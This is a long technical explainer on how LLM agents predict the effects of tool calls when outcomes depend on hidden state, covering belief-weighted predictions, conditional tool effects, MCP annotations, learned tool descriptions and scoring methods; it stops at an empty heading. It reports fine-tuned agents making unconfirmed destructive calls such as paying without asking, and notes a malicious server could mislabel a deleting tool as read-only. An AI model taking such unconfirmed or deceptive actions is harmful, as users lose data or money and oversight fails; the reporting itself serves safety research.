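# How LLM agents predict the effects of their tool calls when the outcome depends on hidden state

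## What an action-outcome model is and what hidden state does to it

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes its task or stops. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual design as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow (the logic that decides what runs next and when to stop). Only the tools let the model affect anything beyond its own text. The tools in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) range from a calculator to a scientific simulation engine to a full desktop. To use a tool, the agent issues a tool call, which *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tool's name together with values for its parameters. For example, a call to "close ticket" would include the ticket's number. An agent that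 works through a browser clicks, types and scrolls instead.

An agent chooses a tool call based on what it expects the call to do. When it closes a ticket, it expects the ticket to be closed afterwards, and may also expect the customer to get an email. The action-outcome model is whatever produces these expectations. Part of it is in the LLM's weights, which contain rough knowledge of what common commands do from training on manuals and code. Part may be in the prompt, where a developer has described the tools. Some systems add a simulator, a separate model that predicts the result of a proposed action without carrying it out. Researchers often call a simulator a "world model", but usage varies. Upreti and colleagues use the term to cover what the tools do, the agent's own limits and the requirements of the user's task.

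### State, observation and history

The state of an environment is everything about it at a given moment that can affect what happens next. Gupta and colleagues built their test environment on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use to run IT support and other internal processes. They define its state as every record in every table of the database, and a realistic company has thousands of tables. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that works across a company's digital workspace, where the state may include the contents of millions of files, the configuration of services and the system logs. No one can put all of that into an LLM's input, because it is too large and access restrictions put much of it off limits.

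Each tool call returns an observation, such as an updated record, a success message or an error. The history, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ), is the sequence of observations o and actions a so far. The agent has only this history to go on, and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) accordingly models LLM agents as acting on their observation history and not on the underlying state. Hidden state is any fact that affects the outcome of a call and that the agent has not observed.

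How much counts as hidden depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, represent the state of a web task by the page's accessibility tree, a structured text listing of the elements on the page. This representation is convenient for comparing how agents search, but it is too narrow for predicting the effect of a click on "Submit", because that effect depends on server records that are not in the tree.

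### Predicting the result of a call

Two functions describe how the environment behaves. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The observation function Ω(o | s′) gives the probability that the agent then receives observation o. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, consists of these two functions, the sets of possible states, actions and observations, a reward for each action in each state, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The reward is used to choose actions, but T and Ω are enough to predict their effects.

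If the agent could see the state s, its prediction would be a single sum over the states that might follow:

P(o | s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Ω(o | s′)

Li and colleagues call this the true next-observation distribution, and it is what a simulator tries to approximate. But the agent does not see s. The best it can have is a belief b(s), a probability for each state the environment may be in, given the history. By the ordinary rules of probability,

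P(o | h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h, a) P(o | s, h, a)

and two simplifications apply. The agent picks its action on the basis of the history alone, so the choice carries no extra information about the state, and P(s | h, a) is just b(s). Also, the state by definition contains everything relevant to what comes next, so once s is fixed the history adds nothing, and P(o | s, h, a) equals P(o | s, a). Putting both in gives the agent's prediction:

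P(o | h, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Ω(o | s′)

The prediction is an average of what the call would return in each state the environment may be in, weighted by the belief in that state. Leaving out Ω gives the prediction for the resulting state, P(s′ | h, a) = Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a). This is usually the prediction the user cares about, since it concerns what happens to the data rather than what the reply will look like.

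Most business software is close to deterministic: the same call in the same state gives the same result. T(s′ | s, a) is then 1 for a single s′ and 0 for all others. If the reply is fixed as well, the double sum reduces to the total belief in the states that lead to that reply. The prediction is still probabilistic, but all of its uncertainty comes from b. *Planning with Incomplete Information* makes the same point about planning programs, where actions have non-deterministic effects on the planner's beliefs because the planner cannot predict the observations. In an agent's logs, an identical call might succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday because someone changed a setting in between, and the developer may mistake the difference for noise.

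### An example: the purge call

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to clear old records out of a test system. The agent's "purge" tool deletes every record more than a year old from the database specified in a setting. The agent has an accurate description of the tool but has not read the setting. Given what it has seen so far, there is a 0.95 probability that the setting specifies a test copy and a 0.05 probability that it specifies the live database. Both databases contain old records, and the tool returns "purge completed" in either case.

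| The setting names | Belief | What the call does | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| the test copy | 0.95 | deletes old records from the test copy | "purge completed" |
| the live database | 0.05 | deletes old records from the live database | "purge completed" |

The probability that the call deletes live records is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the probability that it deletes test records is 0.95. The probability of the reply "purge completed" is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1. So the agent can predict the reply with certainty and still face a one-in-twenty risk of deleting live data. The reply is equally likely under both settings, so receiving it leaves the agent's belief at 0.95 and 0.05. If the live database were much larger than the test one, a tool that also reported the number of deleted records might reveal the mistake, but only after the deletion.

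The 0.05 reflects what the agent knows, not how the system behaves. The setting has one value, so if it names the live database, the call will hit the live database every time. An agent that considers only the most likely outcome ("this will clean the test copy") is right in nineteen such cases out of twenty, but it ignores the harmful one, where the call cleans the live database. Whether the agent should read the setting first depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

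### Hidden values, hidden rules and chance

In the purge example the agent lacks a single value. It may also lack the rules. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, write the transition function of a business platform as P(s′ | s, a, c), where c is the configuration of one customer's installation: its business rules, workflows, approval policies, service-level definitions and access control lists. Two companies can run the same product, hold the same records and issue the same call, and get different results because c differs. If the agent has not seen c, its belief has to cover states and configurations together, and the prediction becomes

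P(o | h, a) = Σ b(s, c) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, c) Ω(o | s′)

with the outer sum running over every pair of s and c.

Formally, c could be counted as part of the state, as Li and colleagues do when they list service configurations among the state's contents. A setting that switches some behaviour on or off could be classed as either state or a rule. Keeping rules separate is useful in practice because an agent can simply look up a value, but for a rule it has to find out that the rule exists, work out whether the call will trigger it, and then do the same for any further rule that the resulting change triggers.

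In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent assigns two assets to a user whose clearance level is high enough for both. The agent doesn't know about two workflows. One runs whenever asset assignments change and lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three assets. The other runs whenever a clearance level changes and removes any asset above the user's new level. The assignment therefore lowers the user's clearance, and the user then loses assets, but the agent sees only a success message for each assignment. Side effects are changes beyond the one the agent issued the call to make, and a cascade is a chain of side effects in which one change triggers the rule that makes the next.

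Chance is the variation that would remain even if the agent knew the whole state and all the rules. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes it as an action having different results even when applied in exactly the same state, as when a robot tries to move but sometimes stays put or overshoots. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "turn off lights" action that works with 90% probability and otherwise fails because of network latency or a system error. If those failures are independent of each other, a second attempt cuts the probability that the lights stay on from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas repeating a purge on the wrong database does not help. The boundary between chance and hidden state is not sharp either, because in practice "chance" covers whatever the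 modeller has decided not to track. An engineer watching the network might have seen the failure coming, and would treat it as hidden state.

Reading hidden state can remove the uncertainty it causes, but not the uncertainty due to chance. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.95 to the setting naming the test copy and 0.05 to it naming the live database. Suppose also that one purge request in a hundred gets lost on the way to the server, independently of the setting. The agent then predicts a purge of the test copy with probability 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, a purge of the live database with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, and no deletion with probability 0.01. If it then reads the setting with a read-only call, which returns information and changes nothing, and finds that the setting names the test copy, the probabilities become 0.99, 0 and 0.01. The read rules out a purge of the live database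 but doesn't change the chance that the request gets lost. The agent can learn only how often such losses happen.

On the platform that Nair and colleagues study, hidden rules and workflows are stored as records with explicit conditions and actions, so an agent with the right permissions can read them. They regard most effects as recoverable in this way, at least in principle, because the database schema determines defaults and constraints, and the active business rules determine the cascades. They expect the remaining effects to be only partly recoverable, because these also depend on the order in which the engine executes the rules and on other internal behaviour that the stored configuration does not show. I would not call these effects random, since the engine may well do the same thing every time.

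An agent has no way to discover some hidden state. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports on a simulated coding agent with hidden variables, in a world small enough (46 reachable states) to compute expected task times exactly. A controller that knew the hidden variables would need 18.82 minutes per task, while an LLM that reasoned about what each move would reveal needed 32.21. Part of that gap is due to poor decisions, but no agent could close all of it, because no available move reveals the remaining information. The world is artificial, and Claude, Anthropic's LLM, wrote its probabilities, so the size of the gap means little outside it. But many real systems also have no call that would return the hidden fact.

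### Where software keeps its hidden state

For someone building an agent, it is useful to sort the sources of hidden state by how long a reading stays good.

Unread records are the most obvious source of hidden state. A call to delete a customer may fail, or do far more than expected, depending on the orders attached to that customer. Environment settings such as the one in the purge example rarely change, but a single setting can redirect every call the agent makes. Permissions are another source, since the same request may succeed under an administrator's account, fail under a clerk's, or return a shortened list with no sign that anything is missing. Once the agent has read any of these, the information often stays accurate for the length of a task, but not always. Nair and colleagues point out that administrators keep modifying the rules of a running system.

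Session state, such as the current directory in a command line or the logged-in user on a website, is more fragile. A command to delete all files does something quite different after a change of directory. Delayed jobs are harder still, because the change that matters has not happened yet. On ServiceNow, updating one field can start a service-level timer or schedule a notification, and some workflows run asynchronously, after the tool has replied. An agent that checks the record right after its call may find nothing wrong and miss a change that happens an hour later.

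Other users are also a source of hidden state. Shared workspaces persist from one task to the next, and other people and programs can change them while the agent is deciding what to do. Copies of the same agent can interfere with each other too. Li and colleagues describe parallel attempts at a task in a single live environment, where one attempt deletes an item and the others find that it no longer exists when they try to read it. Reading the state before acting helps only to a limited extent, because the state can change after the agent reads it.

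### Earlier work on actions and incomplete information

Researchers were writing down what actions need and what they change long before LLMs. STRIPS, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970; Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), represents each action by a name with parameters, a precondition that must hold before the action, and its effects. The effects are an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that the planner can no longer rely on. For example, moving the robot from x to y deletes "the robot is at x" and adds "the robot is at y".

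The lists also dealt with the frame problem. An earlier logic-based system needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as the positions of objects when the robot moves. STRIPS lists only what changes and assumes that the rest stays the same. This saves a great deal of work and is safe as long as the lists are complete. No list includes the workflow that strips a user of assets, so an agent relying on the lists would wrongly predict that the user keeps them. The planning language PDDL later standardised this way of describing actions, and *Contract2Tool* (2026) now applies preconditions and effects to the tools of LLM agents.

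Classical planners of this kind also assumed a known starting state and deterministic actions, so they could calculate the current state without observing it. In the early 1990s a group at the University of Washington dropped the assumption of a known starting state. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presented a "softbot", a software robot that issued commands such as ftp and mail through a Unix shell. Its situation was close to that of a present-day LLM agent. To look up an email address with a utility called netfind, it needed the person's name and either a city or an institution. If it lacked the institution, it planned to find that first, for instance from a bibliographic database. Etzioni and Weld also warned about side effects. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files without backing them up. A planner that guarantees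 to reach the goal doesn't prevent this, because many plans reach the same goal with different side effects.

The softbot's planner had to distinguish what was false from what was unknown. Classical planners treated any fact missing from their model as false. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, labeled each fact true, false or unknown, and separated effects that change the world from effects that only inform the planner. Listing a directory reveals which files are in it and that there are no others. Compressing a file makes its length unknown again. Their planner assumed that no hidden outside events would invalidate its information while it planned and acted. The softbot relaxed this assumption by attaching expiry times to its beliefs.

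But the label "unknown" doesn't show how likely each possibility is. It applies equally to a setting that names the test copy with probability 0.95 and one that does so with probability 0.5, though few people would run the purge in the second case. Kaelbling and colleagues made this argument with the example of a lock, where someone fairly sure of the combination may reasonably try it before looking for better information. They brought the POMDP from operations research into AI, along with its representation of belief as a probability distribution. P(o | h, a) is the normalising term in their formula for updating the belief after each observation. They did not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both.

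The calculation takes so much computation that even the exact algorithm they proposed became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and a ServiceNow installation has thousands of tables. LLM agents avoid this limit because they don't do the calculation. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that their belief is only implicit in memory, and that their actions are strings of text drawn from an effectively infinite space. The formula can therefore be used to judge an agent's predictions, but it doesn't describe how the agent makes them. If an agent has the information in the purge example and is asked how likely the call is to delete live records, it should answer about 0.05.

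## Describing what each tool does and what its effect depends on

An agent can give an outcome the right probability only if its action-outcome model includes that outcome. In the purge example, the agent knew from the tool's description that a setting determines which database the call cleans. If the description had been "deletes old records from the test system", the agent would have given no probability to the call cleaning the live database. A useful description therefore lists each possible outcome of a call and the condition that produces it.

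### Effects with conditions

A STRIPS action has fixed lists of what it adds and deletes. A conditional effect applies only under a stated condition, and PDDL has the keyword "when" for it. Suppose the purge example also involves a permission and a rule that deletes invoices together with the records they belong to. A description of the tool might then look like this:

```
purge()
  precondition: the account may delete records in the database
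                that purge_target names
  effects:      when purge_target = test:
                  delete records over a year old from the test copy
                when purge_target = live:
                  delete records over a year old from the live database
                when purge_target = live and delete_invoices = on:
                  also delete the invoices of those records
  reads:        purge_target, delete_invoices, record dates
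  writes:       test records, live records, live invoices
  idempotent:   yes
  destructive:  yes
```

If the precondition fails, the call changes nothing and returns "permission denied". The "writes" entry has to name both databases because the call has no argument that selects one. Even the "idempotent" entry depends on hidden state, since it is true only if, between two calls, nobody changes the setting and no other record turns a year old.

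The outcome table has one row for each hidden condition that affects the result. The beliefs below assign probability 1 to the account being able to delete from the test copy, 0.4 to the live database rejecting the deletion, and 0.5 to the invoice rule being on.

| Hidden condition | Belief | What the call changes | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| setting names the test copy | 0.95 | deletes old test records | "purge completed" |
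| setting names the live database, account may not delete there | 0.02 | nothing | "permission denied" |
| setting names the live database, account may delete, invoice rule off | 0.015 | deletes old live records | "purge completed" |
| setting names the live database, account may delete, invoice rule on | 0.015 | deletes old live records and their invoices | "purge completed" |

The probability of losing live records is 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.03, and the probability of losing invoices is 0.015. The reply now gives the agent a little information. "Purge completed" has probability 0.98, and after receiving it the agent should assign a probability of 0.03 / 0.98, or about 0.031, to having deleted live records. "Permission denied" would mean that the setting names the live database.

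Apart from the agent's beliefs, which change as it learns more, the table gives the transition and observation functions for this one action. The tool's author can write that part once. Three yes/no conditions could produce eight rows, but four are enough here because the permission and the invoice rule matter only in some cases. With ten conditions that all matter, the table would need 1,024 rows, and a list of conditional effects would be shorter.

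A single rating from safe to dangerous cannot replace the separate entries. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that deleting is idempotent but its order relative to other calls matters, while adding one to a counter can happen in any order but repeating it changes the result. Whether order matters can depend on hidden state. In an example from the tianpan.co blog post *Tool Call Ordering Is a Partial Order, Not a Set*, an agent can refresh its login token before or after fetching data, unless the token has expired.

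### EffectWorld: training small models on declared effects

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tests how much such declarations help small open models. The paper's simulated office, EffectWorld, has 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has an effect type, a flag for idempotence and a "footprint", which lists the data it reads and changes. For example, the tool that moves a calendar event reads and writes the event whose identifier it receives.

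| Effect type | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure | computes from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | skip it if the value is already known |
| read | looks at the state without changing it | list emails | do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| write | makes a change that a later call can correct | move an event | read the current state first |
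| destructive | makes a change that no call can take back | delete an event, send an email | propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

Whether a tool counts as "write" or "destructive" depends on the consequences of using it. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but the effect can't be undone once the recipients have read it.

A program called the replay verifier judges a run by rerunning the agent's recorded calls on a fresh copy of the starting state and comparing them with the declarations. A run is "effect-safe" if every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed, every write follows a read of the same resource, and no non-idempotent write occurs twice. For the task to count as solved, the final state must also meet the goal, the answer must contain the required facts, and nothing outside the goal may have changed. The program that generates a task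 also generates its goal conditions and a reference solution, so the verifier doesn't need human labels or a second LLM as judge.

The check needs an environment it can reset and correct declarations. EffectWorld's declarations are correct because the same people wrote them and the tools. The check can also miss errors, because the simulated user confirms any proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong event.

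Kovalenko and Redchych trained adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and kept the model's own weights fixed. The model learned to reproduce the assistant's turns in 5,976 correct EffectWorld solutions and 14,999 tool-use conversations from public collections. Training on an earlier mix that contained stock refusals ("I don't have access to a tool that can do that") cut the model's accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common benchmark for tool calls, from 88.0% to 31.4%. Filtering out the refusals raised it to 84.8%. They also trained some versions to avoid examples of bad calls, such as a deletion without confirmation, but none of these did better on new kinds of tasks than further training on good examples.

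Success rose from 52.6% to 99.2% on office tasks of the kinds used in training. It rose from 51.7% to 81.5% on a harder set with new kinds of tasks and irrelevant tools, and from 74.4% to 82.6% in an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training. In the shop, the adapter also used about a third as many output tokens as the original model.

Effect discipline, the habit of following the safety rules, carried over much less well. The original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and the first adapter made none. But in the shop, where such calls spend or refund money, the number rose from 7 to 24 over 547 tasks. Success at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the adapter, because the adapters often paid without asking. Success at changing a delivery address fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%, because they did not read the order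 first.

Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to training, where the model saw the tools' names, descriptions and parameters but never their effect types. The system prompt stated the rules in words, but the model seems to have learned to confirm before calling particular tools rather than before any call that is hard to undo. To test this, they wrote the effect types into the descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld examples. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, while unconfirmed destructive calls fell only from 24 to 19, a change within the noise. These results fit their explanation, but confirming it would require a version with far more renaming.

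Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, their unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. These models had solved less than 15% of the shop tasks before training, so part of the increase may come from reaching the checkout more often. That explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, because it could already do most of the tasks.

EffectWorld's declarations have no "when" clauses. A footprint is a pattern over a call's arguments, so it cannot express that a setting redirects the purge. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to act on fixed labels for familiar tools, but not whether they would handle conditional labels.

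### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting LLM applications to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client (the application that runs the agent) lists and calls them. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a tool by its name, a description, a schema for its inputs and some optional fields. One optional field, "annotations", describes the tool's behaviour. It holds a display title and four true-or-false hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, gives the hints' meanings and defaults.

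| Hint | What "true" means | Value to assume if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool does not change its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | the tool may make destructive changes and not only additions | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as web search does | true |

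A client that follows the defaults treats a tool without hints as one that may destroy data. A client might run a read-only tool without asking the user and show a warning before running a destructive one.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's author writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them. A malicious server could mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, and a client that relied on that hint would skip the confirmation that might have stopped the deletion. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog post of March 2026, one of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked during the original review how a client could use information it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. Relying on a false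 "read-only" hint is riskier than relying on a false "destructive" one, because it can lead to data loss rather than an unnecessary confirmation dialog.

Many tools also lack hints. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry, without calling any of them. At least one hint was present on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the collection and had filled in all four hints on every tool. Excluding that publisher, 52.8% of the tools had at least one hint. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) started a random sample of locally installed servers and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Although the two samples cover different kinds of servers, both suggest that clients will often have to fall back on the defaults.

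Even complete and accurate hints give an agent little information about hidden state. A tool has one set of hints for all its calls, so a tool that can run any database query has to be marked destructive even when the query only reads. The purge tool is destructive whether it cleans the test copy or the live database, so an agent can't tell from the hint which one a call will clean. The hints also can't carry an idempotency key, which lets a server recognise a repeated request. An MCP interest group is considering whether servers should work out some annotations at the time of the call, which could in principle let a server check the setting first.

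The July specification does help with session state. The protocol no longer has sessions, so the specification advises servers to return an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket's identifier, which the agent passes to later calls. The agent can then see which basket a call will affect, though it may still not know what is in the basket.

### What descriptions leave out

A tool's description can be accurate but omit most of the tool's effects. In the asset example from Gupta and colleagues, "assigns an asset to a user" is true on every installation of the platform, but it omits the two workflows that cause the user to lose assets. The vendor writes one description for all customers and cannot list the rules that customers add later, so those rules have to come from the installation itself.

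The same example shows why footprints tend to be too short. Someone who writes one from the tool's code will list the asset assignment but miss the user's clearance level, because a workflow, not the tool, changes it. With outside services, the writer may not even have the code. Trofimov and Novikov note that booking a flight is a single operation for the caller, but for the airline it is a workflow of steps that the caller never sees.

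Tool descriptions can also become outdated. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 MCP servers for 88.6 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in that time. The other descriptions may still be accurate, since many of the tools may not have changed either. But MCP's change notification covers the list of available tools, so a tool that keeps its name and parameters can start behaving differently without the client being notified.

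### Learning descriptions from trial calls

An agent can also learn what a tool does by trying it. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), DRAFT repeatedly gathers experience with a tool, analyses that experience, and rewrites the tool's documentation. Play2Prompt also uses trial and error, and according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), it refines both the documentation and usage examples without human-labelled data.

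Both methods test each tool separately, with made-up requests. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpaqueToolsBench* that such tests miss behaviour that appears only in a sequence of calls. Their method, ToolObserver, has an agent attempt whole tasks, and an "editor" LLM then revises the tool descriptions using the recorded runs. In one test, they scrambled the names of BFCL functions and removed all documentation. With GPT-5 as the agent, ToolObserver reached an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.44 for Play2Prompt, which used about 7.5 times as many tokens to explore.

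Their chess test comes closer to testing conditional effects. The agent chooses among four undocumented tools that each play a move, and each tool is strong in a different phase of the game. GPT-5 picked the best tool 23.5% of the time without descriptions, 35.8% with Play2Prompt's, 40.1% with ToolObserver's and 64.4% with perfect ones. So trial runs can reveal some of the conditions a tool's usefulness depends on, but here they closed less than half of the gap between no descriptions and perfect ones. A hidden setting would be harder to learn about than the phase of a chess game, which is visible on the board, because runs that look the same to the agent can have different outcomes.

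In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the agent raw tool responses instead of rewritten documentation. Before any task, a model tries out the tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy that it can reset, and stores the responses. During a task, the agent sees up to three relevant excerpts before each step. On 800 multi-step BFCL tasks, this raised the success rate of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 41.75% to 49.75% while using 9% more tokens. Play2Prompt reached 46.13% with 2.3 times the original tokens. EasyTool, which condenses the existing documentation without calling any tools, reached 48.38% with twice the original tokens. The difference in success rate between probing and EasyTool was within the noise, so the advantage of probing over EasyTool is that it uses fewer tokens.

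The gain comes from seeing what tools return, as excerpts with responses scored 3.58 points higher than the same calls without them. Field names, formats and the order in which calls depend on each other carry over from the sandbox to the live task, but the agent has to fetch its own identifiers. If a tool's behaviour changes, someone has to probe it again. The method also never shows the agent a failed call, so it would leave out the "permission denied" row of the purge table.

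Trial calls can miss rare conditions. If the setting names the live database in 5% of sandbox trials, the chance of missing that case in 20 independent trials is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 trials to bring the chance below 5%. If the sandbox always points to the test copy, as a careful developer would arrange, no number of trials will show what happens when the setting names the live database. Because the reply is "purge completed" either way, the trials have to compare the databases before and after the call.

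### Combining written and learned descriptions

Written declarations cover rare and harmful outcomes better than trial calls do. An author who can read the code will see the branch for the live database even if it has never run. Kovalenko and Redchych's format requires only an effect type, a flag and a footprint pattern per tool. Trial calls are better at finding details that authors forget to write down, such as the exact form of an identifier, and they can expose incorrect declarations. Rewriting alone is unlikely to add conditions to a description that has no field for them. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026), a study of tool documentation across 14 datasets, notes that earlier methods mostly rewrite, correct or compress existing fields.

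A developer who controls the sandbox can check the written conditions with trial calls. The purge tool takes four runs, one for each row of the outcome table. For each run, the developer sets the setting, the permission and the invoice rule by hand, then compares the databases before and after. Trofimov and Novikov recommend recording which properties of a tool are established, which are assumed and which are unknown. After the four runs, the developer could mark the purge tool's listed effects as established for the sandbox. The effects of any workflows that exist only on the live system would stay unknown, and a planner that works with incomplete descriptions can then treat them as possible instead of assuming they don't occur.

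## Testing how well an agent predicts the effects of its calls

Comparing the database before and after a call can check an agent's predictions as well as a tool's description. The tester needs a copy of the environment that can be reset, and a log of every change to its data. Each trial then has five steps:

1. Freeze the copy in a known state and give the agent only the history it would have in real use.
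2. Let the agent propose a call, or choose one for it.
3. Record the agent's prediction before the call runs, including which fields will change, their old and new values, and the reply.
4. Execute the call and wait for any delayed jobs to finish.
5. Compare the prediction with the log.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) shows that such copies are practical for commercial software. The benchmark runs replicas of business APIs in containers (isolated packages that start afresh for each trial) and compares the data before and after the agent acts. It counts any change that the task's author did not list as an unintended side effect. Although the benchmark grades only agents' actions, researchers could use the same logs to grade their predictions.

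The prediction has to be specific, because "the ticket will be updated" is too vague to check against a log. Gupta and colleagues record the table, column, old value and new value for each change. One of their sample logs for an update operation lists 88 changes across four tables.

### Scoring a list of predicted changes

Suppose an agent assigns a laptop to a user who already holds three assets, on a system with the clearance workflows described earlier. The agent predicts three changes, but the log records four.

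| Change | Predicted | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| laptop's owner: nobody → the user | yes | yes |
| laptop's status: in stock → in use | yes | yes |
| laptop's location: warehouse → office | yes | no |
| user's clearance: 3 → 2 | no | yes |
| phone's owner: the user → nobody | no | yes |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of changes that were both predicted and real, divided by the number that were predicted, real, or both. If an agent predicts three changes and four occur, with two in common, there are five distinct changes and the IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. It is useful to report precision and recall as well, because IoU alone doesn't show whether an agent invents changes or misses them. In this example, precision is 0.67 because two of the three predictions were right, and recall is 0.5 because the agent predicted two of the four real changes.

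IoU also gives every change the same weight, even though the two changes the agent missed, both part of the cascade, matter more to the user than the laptop's status. And a nearly correct prediction can lower the score. If the agent had also predicted that the clearance would fall, but had wrongly put the change at 3 to 1, the union would have grown to six and the score would have dropped to 2/6.

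A high score can come from predicting that nothing unusual happens. In an example from *CTE-Bench* (2026), a model sees a service answer some calls, learns of an edit to the service's code, and must predict the replies to 40 further calls. Predicting the replies the old code would give gets 34 of the 40 right, or 85%, but none of the six that the edit changes. Three of those six are direct rejections, and the other three differ only because the rejections left some counters at different values. A tester should score side effects separately and compare the agent with a baseline that predicts none.

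### The limit that hidden state sets

Suppose the agent's history fits two possibilities. With probability 0.7 a hidden rule is off and the user keeps their clearance, and with probability 0.3 it is on and they lose a level. An agent that always answers "keeps" is right 70% of the time. If it answers "keeps" with probability q, it is right with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is never more than 0.7. The answer can depend only on the history, and the history is the same in both cases. No predictor with that history, however capable, can do better on average. In general the limit for one history is the probability of its most likely outcome, and the limit for a whole test is the average of these over its histories.

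An accuracy of 70% may be the best an agent can do without seeing the hidden setting, or it may be poor. A tester who controls the sandbox can find out which by showing the agent the hidden setting and running the same trials again.

Accuracy has another weakness here: it gives the same result for an agent that knows about the 30% risk and one that is certain there is no risk. The Brier score tells them apart. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The expected scores for "keeps" are:

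- forecast of 0.7: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- forecast of 1: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

For any forecast q, the expected score is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest at q = 0.7. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the score to a 1950 paper by Brier and notes that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes, whatever that probability is. Some benchmarks, such as *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), add up the squared errors for all outcomes, which here gives 0.42 and 0.60 instead.

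The two parts of the formula have different causes. An agent that had read the setting could forecast 0 or 1 correctly every time and score 0, so the 0.21 comes from not knowing the setting. The additional 0.09 for the certain forecast comes from overconfidence, and the agent could avoid it without learning anything new.

IoU, by contrast, can reward an agent for ignoring the cascade. Suppose a call always makes one change, and a hidden rule adds two more with probability 0.3. Predicting only the certain change gives an expected IoU of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8, while predicting all three gives 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.53. An agent that maximizes expected IoU will therefore leave out the side effects, even though it gives them a 30% chance. It is better to ask the agent for the probability of each important change and score those probabilities.

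Rare harms are harder to test because a correct forecast scores only slightly better than one that ignores the risk. In the purge example, the correct forecast for deleting live records is 0.05, which has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, while a forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.05. If outcomes are drawn at random, the tester needs about 300 independent trials before the expected gap is twice its standard error. The tester can avoid needing so many trials by running the call once under each setting and weighting the two scores by 0.95 and 0.05.

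Agents don't usually volunteer probabilities. In an example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a trained model considers several ways a customer might respond, then outputs only one. When agents do give numerical predictions, the predictions are unreliable. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents that wrote algorithms had to predict a range for each algorithm's score beforehand. The score fell within that range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the version of the agent, and most misses were below it. The agents' forecasts did not improve over a run, although they could see their past predictions. Predicting the quality of their own code is a different task from predicting a database change, but a tester should expect similar overconfidence.

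### Early tests on web pages

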